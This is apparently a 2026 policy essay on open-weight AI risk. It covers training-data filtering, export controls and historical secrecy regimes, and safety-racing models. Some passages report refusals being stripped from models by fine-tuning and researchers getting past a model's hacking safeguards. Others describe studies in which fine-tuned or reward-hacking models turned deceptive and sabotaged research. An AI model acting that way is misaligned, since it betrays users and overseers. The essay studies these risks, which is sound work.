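Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to go further than filtering in *DETER*. They trained models on filtered text but interrupted the training with steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. To bring a model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The method did some damage to the model's other knowledge, but the trade-off improved as models got bigger.

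This is promising, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 2,800 times as large as that model, and earlier methods also looked strong until other people attacked them.

Another approach is to gather the dangerous knowledge into a small share of the weights during training and delete those weights before release. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that the developer then has two models from one training run. It could keep the complete one on its own servers for vetted virologists and publish the other. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a developer that has filtered its data can also add the material back for trusted users at reasonable cost, but doing so would still be expensive for an outsider.

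It is not yet clear how well filtering works in the largest models. In experiments on models with up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models than in smaller ones. However, larger models also learn more from each document, so the few documents a filter misses may matter more.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Most developers test the model they are about to publish, not what someone else could turn it into. OpenAI tested both before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data, OpenAI's own best training methods, and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, though not enough to train such a model from scratch.

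Refusal rates on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. It also did much better on biology tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because further training made it better at searching the web. On four outside tests it scored about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3, and 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

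In the hacking tests, by contrast, the released model had never refused, so there were no refusals to remove, and specialised training barely improved its scores. Neither version could break into any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of the failures came from problems that had little to do with security, such as misjudging how long things would take, mishandling tools and abandoning good ideas too early.

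The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model fell short of the company's "High" danger threshold in both fields. OpenAI published the model because it was too weak to be very dangerous even with its safeguards removed, and because similar open-weight models already existed. That reasoning was sound in 2025, but it is much less reassuring for an open-weight model that matches Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach dangerous levels.

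The study also suggests that partial filtering may have little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half, with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on all of the data. They found no clear difference in biology, probably because a model that reads the same facts in many texts can miss half of those texts and still learn the subject. By contrast, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything it could find.

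### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of filtering hacking

Moonshot AI's filtering of training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest test so far on a leading model. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training text and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. For the public version, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

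It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux operating system's core. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to build an attack that could run any program on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
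| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points on its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but an attacker would still have a very good chance of success because the model completed the other 81 per cent.

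Most of the skill evidently came from somewhere else, most likely from ordinary programming. To repair a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, trace what happens to data at each step and find where the programmer made a false assumption. To attack the program, it has to do the same things and then exploit the mistake. If a developer removed all of this from the training data, nobody would want the model for programming. The gpt-oss results fit this explanation, since that model failed at hacking mainly because it lacked general competence, which developers have spent the past year improving.

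The comparison may understate what filtering can do. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as Kimi K3, so the cuts could not remove anything the base had already learned. A model filtered from the start, as in *Deep Ignorance*, might have lost more. Nobody has published such an experiment on a model of this size, and it would be expensive.

Britain's AISI had only the public version, so it could not compare the two, but its tests show how much ability was left. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attacks on a small simulated company network, at a cost of about $42 per success, while Claude Mythos 5 completed two of ten. Kimi refused none of AISI's tasks, so the testers did not have to modify or trick it.

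Moonshot said it did not want its public models to extend what the best AI can do in hacking, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been available for at least three months. The release met that standard, but Moonshot did not promise a harmless model, and the standard allows public models to be better at hacking each time closed models improve.

### Why biology may be different

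A model trained without facts such as which mutation lets a virus spread through the air should have more difficulty filling the gap from general knowledge than Kimi K3.1 Pro had with hacking. A programmer can often find a flaw by reasoning about the code, but biological facts of this kind have to be discovered in a laboratory, and they are published in relatively few documents.

Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering their training data. Evo 2, which works with DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The public version of ESM3, which works with proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Sequence data is easier to filter than web pages because scientific databases label each sequence with the organism it came from.

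The fields differ only in degree. Good laboratory technique is a general skill too, and a model that can diagnose a failed experiment on harmless yeast may also be able to diagnose one on a dangerous organism. Casper and colleagues find that filtering has worked best when developers removed whole areas of science, and less well for narrow topics. A filter broad enough to last may therefore remove knowledge that is useful to doctors and vaccine researchers, who would need a closed model that still had it.

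### Losing alignment by accident

Many people fine-tune a model only to make it better at writing legal letters or answering questions about their products, and they can weaken its safeguards without noticing. Hossain and colleagues list this as a separate danger from deliberate tampering, because the user means no harm and nobody may think to test the model's safety again.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's conduct more broadly, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. When the researchers then asked the model a selection of open questions on other subjects, about a fifth of its answers were clearly misaligned. Some praised tyrants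 or said that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

In a second version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but the model fine-tuned on these examples behaved normally on the other questions, so the insecure code alone doesn't explain the change. A plausible explanation is that the first set of examples taught the model to act like someone who secretly harms the people they work for, and that the model also acted this way in other conversations.

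Few honest companies would deliberately train a model on sabotaged code, but some could do something similar by accident. A company might reward a model for passing automatic tests without noticing that it had learned to cheat on them. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in this way also began to deceive and to sabotage research. So a business could download a well-aligned model and make it less trustworthy by training it carelessly.

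Accidental damage to a model's safeguards is easier to repair than deliberate tampering, because the user wants the model to behave well. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model with emergent misalignment. A publisher of open weights could supply such examples with the model, along with a simple test to run after fine-tuning.

### What a partial safeguard is worth

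A safeguard that determined people can remove may still stop less determined people. Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Someone who asks a chatbot in a moment of rage for help with a weapon is unlikely to rent chips and retrain a model first.

How much a safeguard adds depends on what an attacker needs to undo it. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers can build in a meaningful barrier at all, because an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. That would not stop a group that could afford a laboratory. If the attacker also has to assemble $200,000 worth of expert material, a hostile state could still afford it easily, but some groups will fail or give up, and others will need months, during which the police may find them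 and defenders can prepare.

The bigger problem is that one person can remove the safeguards for everyone else by posting a modified copy online. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a new model and only 50 of them know how to remove its safeguards. As long as those 50 keep their modified copies to themselves, the safeguards stop the other 95 per cent. But if each of the 50 has a 5 per cent chance of posting a copy online, there is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one will, and after that the safeguards no longer stop anyone who can find the copy.

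Filtering training data may hold up better than refusals because fewer people are likely to undo it. Many of the people who publish models without refusals seem to do so because refusals annoy them, not to cause harm, and removing refusals takes little effort. Few hobbyists would spend months collecting material on biological weapons just to teach a model what was filtered out, so a modified copy that others could use is less likely to appear.

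Some safeguards that need a host also survive, because the leading models are so large that most people have to use a hosting company, which can install its own safeguards. This protection lasts only until an equally capable model can run on cheaper hardware, and it depends on every host installing safeguards.

A partial safeguard also doesn't help much if a rival model lacks it. In Moonshot's hacking test, the rival open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent, more than the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro. An attacker who noticed the effect of Moonshot's cuts could have downloaded the DeepSeek model instead. The same would happen in biology if just one of the companies that publish leading models didn't filter its training data.

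## What happened when governments tried to control information

People can strip most safeguards from a model once they have its weights, so a government that wants to keep a dangerous ability scarce has to act before the weights get out. Governments have tried to control dangerous information since the 1940s with mixed results, which counts against the sceptic's view that no law can contain weights because they are information. Some laws held for days and some for years. Information about nuclear weapons got out, but the policy mostly worked anyway.

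### Bomb designs

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a class of secrets called "restricted data", which includes almost everything about how to make a nuclear weapon. Restricted data is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official classifies a document. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret", and it stays secret until the government releases it. An amateur who worked out a bomb design without ever working for the government or seeing a classified paper would break the law by publishing it.

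The basic design had already leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, four years later, was nearly a copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. It was also possible to design a bomb without spies. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources, and by 1967 they had a design the laboratory considered credible.

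The best-known court case under the law came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had worked this out from encyclopaedias, interviews and tours of weapons factories. The government sued, and in March Judge Robert Warren ordered the magazine not to publish. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would curtail the magazine's freedom, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear annihilation.

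While the order was in force, which was six months, a researcher helping the magazine found reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described a version of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A local paper in Wisconsin printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November. The born secret rule is still law, and no appeal court has ever ruled on whether it is constitutional.

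Yet nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article. Libya got much more help than any reader of *The Progressive* and still failed to build a bomb. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch company, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. His network later sold Libya centrifuge parts and plans for a bomb. Libya also had oil money, but when it gave up its programme in 2003, it had not enriched any significant amount of uranium.

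The secrecy rule delayed the spread of nuclear weapons a little at best, and the shortage of fissile material accounted for the rest of the delay. Bomb design is therefore a weak precedent for a law on model weights.

### Encryption

Encryption software is a closer match, because it runs on any computer. Until late 1996 the United States treated most of it as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Under a 1992 deal with software companies, officials quickly approved mass-market programs with keys no longer than 40 bits.

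A key is the secret number that unlocks a message. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them one by one. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. The same machines would have needed roughly 10²³ years to find a 128-bit key, the length Americans could use within the United States. Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, had to produce a strong version for North America and a weak one for everyone else.

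In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished a free program for strong encryption called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and a friend posted it on the internet. People abroad had copies within days. Customs officers investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case without charging him.

The rules also exempted printed books. In 1994 the State Department let Bruce Schneier's textbook on cryptography leave the country but refused permission for a floppy disk containing the same code. MIT Press printed PGP's code as a book, and European volunteers later scanned thousands of pages of a newer version to rebuild the program legally.

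Other countries didn't need American code. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. Even complete secrecy had not kept the ideas scarce for long. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented an important method of encryption in 1973, and GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. But three researchers at MIT discovered the same method independently and published it in 1977, only four years after Cocks invented it.

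The software industry opposed the controls because it was losing sales, and courts were beginning to rule against them too. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued after officials treated it as a weapon. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the program's source code was speech, because programmers use code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could hear the case, but in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules. Companies could then sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a technical review, and anyone could post source code online after notifying the government.

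The controls on encryption delayed casual users much more than people who sought it out. A foreigner who wanted strong encryption in 1991 could have it within days. Most people used whatever came with their browser, so weak encryption stayed in general use for much of the decade. That suited intelligence agencies, which wanted to read ordinary traffic. A similar law on AI models would work best against people with no particular interest in getting one, rather than against the people who cause concern.

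The policy also weakened everyone's security. In 2015 researchers found that roughly a third of secure websites still accepted the old export-grade keys. An attacker could make a modern browser use one, then break the key with about $100 of rented computing.

### Spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded the Cold War's COCOM, is an agreement among about forty countries to keep common lists of goods and technology that need export licences. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a device's defences to take data from it or control it. European companies had been selling such programs to governments that used them against dissidents and journalists. The new controls covered the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The drafters left the software itself off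 the list to protect security researchers.

That last item caused years of trouble because someone who finds a flaw in a phone usually has to explain to its maker how an attack would work, and that explanation also teaches how to develop intrusion software. When BIS, the American export control agency, proposed its version of the rules in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, many of them hostile, and dropped that draft. HP stopped sponsoring a contest in Japan that paid hackers to reveal flaws in phones, because its lawyers could not be sure the contest was legal. Wassenaar's members agreed in 2017 to exempt reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The American rules took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original listing.

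Meanwhile the spyware trade carried on, often with licences, since a licensing law restrains only the sales that the government wants to stop. Italy licensed the company Hacking Team to sell its spyware around the world. In July 2015 someone stole 400 gigabytes of the company's files, including its code, and posted them online. Criminals were using one of its attacks within days, and Italy withdrew the licence the following year. Israel is not a member of Wassenaar but licenses similar exports, and it approved sales of Pegasus, spyware that several governments used against journalists.

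Export licensing of spyware had one clear success. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher, a spyware company in Munich, for selling to Turkey without a licence, and the company went out of business in 2022. Prosecutors could act against FinFisher because it had offices, bank accounts and customers who needed technical support, but they could have done nothing about a copy of its code on a forum.

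Rules on biology may have the same fault as the first Wassenaar text. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that export rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if both people are in the United States. A company that tests its model with questions about dangerous germs may therefore need a licence before a foreign employee can read the answers.

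### The 2025 rule on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 mainly covered chips, but it was also the first American attempt to control model weights directly. The controls applied to the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). The threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, more than almost any developer had used at the time.

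Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* notes that the rule exempted published weights. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But each strong open-weight release would then loosen the control, even if it came from a country the rule targeted.

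The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, so nobody found out how well it would have worked. It might have worked tolerably for a while, because the companies it covered already wanted to keep their weights private for commercial reasons.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The next attempt, in June 2026, was to control access to a model rather than its weights. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Project Glasswing partners could use it.

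According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the letter required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

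Anthropic complied under protest, disabling both models for everyone that same day because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and argues that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

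| Date | What the government did | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | – | A few trusted partners | The public |
| 12 June | Required a licence for any foreign person | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Exempted certain "trusted partners" | A set of US organisations | Nobody |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls | A set of US organisations | Nobody |
| 1 July | – | A set of US organisations | The public |

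The exemption of 26 June covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the partners, but it applied only to Mythos 5. The government therefore restored access to the version with fewer safeguards first. This order makes sense because the organisations that received that version operate and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that critics objected that the choice of partners was neither fair nor transparent.

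To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The new filter interrupts harmless programming work more often than the old one.

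The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But a company that receives such a letter on a Friday evening has to obey it first and challenge it later, and this order ended after eighteen days.

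### What the government could not switch off

The June order shows that a government can shut down a hosted model within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The government needed no inspectors, treaty or new law. The premise that nobody can control AI is therefore false for a model that runs in one company's data centres, if the government can enforce its orders against that company.

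The order did much less to control the ability that had worried officials. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones found them too. Every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also write the demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 over something they could have done with other models throughout.

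No comparable order could have withdrawn an open-weight model. The Commerce Department can't instruct a company in Beijing. It could perhaps make Hugging Face, an American company, delete a download page, but websites outside the United States could still offer the file. Isaac Harris, who runs a non-profit, the Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

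The order may also have made open-weight models more attractive. Without notice, customers in allied countries lost a tool they relied on. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to leading models is now a privilege that the country of origin can revoke in days, "without regard to alliances". A Canadian hospital group that had built its security around Fable 5 would have good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, and nobody could later force it to add a filter to that model.

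However, the threat of a shutdown led Anthropic to build and install, within three weeks, a filter that it might otherwise have considered unnecessary. A government that can shut down hosted models can require their developers to use the best available safety methods, though it can't require this of developers abroad. This power makes research on those methods more valuable.

### Whether weights are speech

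A law against publishing weights would be much more intrusive than the June order and might be unconstitutional in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

Bernstein's lawsuit is the obvious precedent for treating weights as speech. A researcher who publishes weights is sharing a discovery with other researchers, who study and test the weights and write papers about them. But the judges in that case relied on programmers' ability to read source code, and they expressly left open whether the machine-readable version of a program was protected. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers, so a court could decide that a model's weights are more like the working parts of a machine than a description of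 one.

If weights are speech, the government could still restrict them, but not through a system like the one it used in June. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censorship board to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. A vague letter that takes effect at once would not meet those requirements.

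Downloads from China might be protected too. In another case from 1965, *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The law violated the American readers' constitutional rights, even though the Chinese authors had none in the matter.

### American policy on open-weight models

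By the second half of 2026, some US officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

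The signatories had a reasonable case. A Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse at home. A more recent Just Security article adds that if American companies stopped publishing weights, governments, universities and start-ups around the world would build on Chinese models instead. China's progress would probably not slow.

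None of this justifies leaving open-weight models untested. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says the industry's campaign "overshot its mark". It argues that the ordinary use of open models, like that of closed ones, carries foreseeable risks, so developers of open models should have to reduce those risks to an acceptable level. The American system of pre-release review reportedly exempts open-weight models, but outsiders can't be sure because the administration has not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the models it covers among the things nobody outside knows.

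Exempting open-weight models from testing before release would be hard to justify on safety grounds, because later tests can't change the copies people have already downloaded. However, Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so a mandatory American review would miss the ones that matter most.

In November the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the models are already widely used across the economy, that much of this use is hard to track, and that no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance customers want. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as the main examples. They used Chinese models for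 customer support, programming and taking inventory.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace it. A cheap model will likewise be expensive to remove once a business has built its products around it. But a downloaded model is harder for an inspector to find than an antenna on a mast, because it may be one file among millions on a company's server.

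Replacing Chinese models in American businesses would protect DoorDash if a model had a hidden flaw, but it would not solve the sceptic's problem, because a gang that wanted to attack DoorDash could still use the model. The chairmen seem to accept that they can't stop the models from circulating. Their main recommendations are to build an American alternative, find out which models companies are running, share information about threats, penalise illicit distillation and work with allies. A bill that advanced in Congress in September similarly aimed to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

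### What China might do

The supply of strong open-weight models now depends largely on a few Chinese companies, so the Chinese government could restrict it more effectively than the American government can. China could add the weights of advanced models to its list of technologies that need an export licence. In August 2020 it added certain recommendation algorithms to that list, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

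There are a few signs of a retreat from open release, none conclusive. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* is about what a retreat would mean for countries that want their own AI. The House Homeland Security Committee regards open release as a Chinese strategy to make the world dependent on Chinese models, and believes that Chinese companies have started to profit from it. If so, they may release fewer open models, because a developer can charge more for a model that customers can't download and run elsewhere. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that some companies also worry about what they release.

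But China has strong reasons to continue. Free models have won its companies users in markets that American companies would otherwise have won. If it stopped, the government would give up that advantage while the United States was restricting China's supply of chips, and it might want something in return.

Even a complete halt in China would only cause a delay. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so the rest of the world would wait roughly three months longer for another developer to catch up and decide to publish.

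### When control has worked

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. But he thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, the few places everyone has to pass through.

The chips that train a model are one such place, and a closed model's servers are another. The June order shows how quickly a government can close those servers, and controlling access to them also makes distillation harder. The companies that host large open-weight models may be a third. Prosecutors can act against a hosting company as they did against FinFisher, although its customers can move to a host in another country.

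Secrecy has worked best when very few people held the information and all of them wanted to keep it secret. In 1939 Leo Szilard began asking fellow physicists to stop publishing research on nuclear fission. A French team refused and published that spring, but by the middle of 1940 American journals were holding papers back. One unpublished result showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists chose heavy water instead, which was extremely scarce, and never got a reactor working. Historians disagree about how much the missing paper contributed to this failure. In 1942, however, a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

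The developers of closed models are in a similar position to those physicists. There are few of them, and they make money by keeping their weights private, so the law has to help protect them from thieves rather than force them to act against their interests. A control on their weights can also be narrow enough to let researchers report flaws, which the first Wassenaar text threatened to prevent, and to let companies sell secure browsers abroad.

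Encryption controls failed partly because programmers in dozens of countries could write their own software and were willing to share it. Far fewer organisations can train a leading AI model, but several of them are in China, and some of those have so far been willing to publish their work. As long as one Chinese developer is willing to publish, an American law can keep a new ability out of general circulation only until that developer catches up, which has usually taken between two and ten months. To hold it back for longer, the United States would need China's agreement, and each government would have to be able to check that the other was complying.

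## Whether safety research lowers total risk when developers race

The example of twenty developers assumed that adopting a safety method does not change a developer's other behaviour, but it might. A company whose models deceive people less often can train bigger ones sooner, or launch them after less testing. Economists call this risk compensation, where people take more risks because a safety improvement has made each one less dangerous. If developers did enough of this, better alignment research would not make the world safer even if every developer used it.

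The best-known dispute about risk compensation concerns cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory seat belts and other safety features by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out the lives saved. Later studies mostly found a much smaller effect. Nobody has comparable data on AI developers, so the evidence about them comes mostly from mathematical models, plus one laboratory experiment.

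### Why racing developers cut corners

Many later models build on one that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out its equations. In the model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is how fast it could work without precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster.

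A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and winning without one is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI causes no disaster is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. It ranges from 0, when a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, when it values that victory no more than a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can just beat it by choosing *s* − Δ. The runner-up then gets *s* − Δ for winning instead of (1 − *e*)*s* for losing, so it gains only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or full safety if the gap is larger than *e*. With a gap of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster if enmity is 1 and a 50 per cent chance if it is 0.4.

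If the capabilities of *n* teams are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, and μ is no larger than *e*, the average risk is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). When μ and *e* both equal 1, the risk is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

The maximum μ reflects how hard it is to build the AI compared with making it fully safe, so research that makes safety easier to achieve raises μ. Doubling μ to 2 lowers the risk with two teams from 67 to 42 per cent. Although teams in this model behave recklessly, making safety easier always lowers the total risk.

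Halving the enmity would have the same effect, because the result depends only on the ratio of μ to *e*. The Windfall Clause that Bova and colleagues study is meant to reduce enmity by having developers promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit. If the winner had to give half of it to causes that every team valued as much as its own victory, the enmity would in effect halve.

It is less clear whether rivals should know how far apart they are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states compete less when they discover a wide gap but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. On balance, openness about capabilities lowers the risk in their model, except when a small lead is likely to decide the race.

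### When a safety advance makes matters worse

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses a race between states that can deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. In such a race, risk compensation weakens or reverses the effect of making the riskiest technologies safer when the competitors are not yet deploying them.

Suppose a government can deploy a cautious version of an AI weapon, with a 2 per cent chance of disaster, or a bold version that is more likely to beat its rival. A government facing a moderately hostile rival will accept up to a 10 per cent chance of disaster for that advantage. One facing a bitter enemy will accept 30 per cent. Researchers then gradually make the bold version safer:

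| Chance of disaster with the bold version | Moderate hostility | Bitter hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Deploys the cautious version: 2% | Deploys the bold version: 20% |
| 8% | Deploys the bold version: 8% | Deploys the bold version: 8% |
| 1% | Deploys the bold version: 1% | Deploys the bold version: 1% |

With moderate hostility, the first advance quadruples the risk, because it makes the bold version just safe enough that the government chooses it. The next advance brings the risk below its original level. Bitter enemies were already choosing the bold version, so every advance lowers their risk. A partial safety advance is therefore more likely to raise the risk among less hostile rivals, although they also start from a lower risk.

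The leading American AI companies fit the left-hand case better, since each would presumably much rather lose to another than cause a disaster. Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 slightly resembles the middle row. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, then released Claude Fable 5 to everyone in June with better safeguards. Researchers at Amazon soon got past those safeguards, but the public may still have gained on balance because defenders could use the model too.

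Even a developer with no rivals can end up in what Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough to be worth launching but not safe enough for everyone else. This can happen whenever the developer would lose less from a disaster than the world would. David Krueger, in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, calls it the "ditch of danger". His example is a system that would earn a billion dollars and has a one in a million chance of killing everybody, which is 8,000 deaths on average. He expects developers to launch such systems.

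The earlier company is worth $50 billion, and its product could cause a catastrophe costing the world $10 trillion. Suppose a launch would earn the company $1 billion and bring $10 billion of benefits in all. The company gains from launching once the chance of catastrophe falls below 2 per cent, but the world gains only once it falls below 0.1 per cent. A safety advance that takes the chance from 3 per cent to just under 2 costs the world nearly $200 billion on average, because it triggers the launch. Every later advance helps, and going from 2 to 1 per cent saves $100 billion on average. The harm from partial progress is therefore a good reason to let somebody other than the developer decide on the launch, but not to stop the research halfway.

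### How much of a safety gain racing gives back

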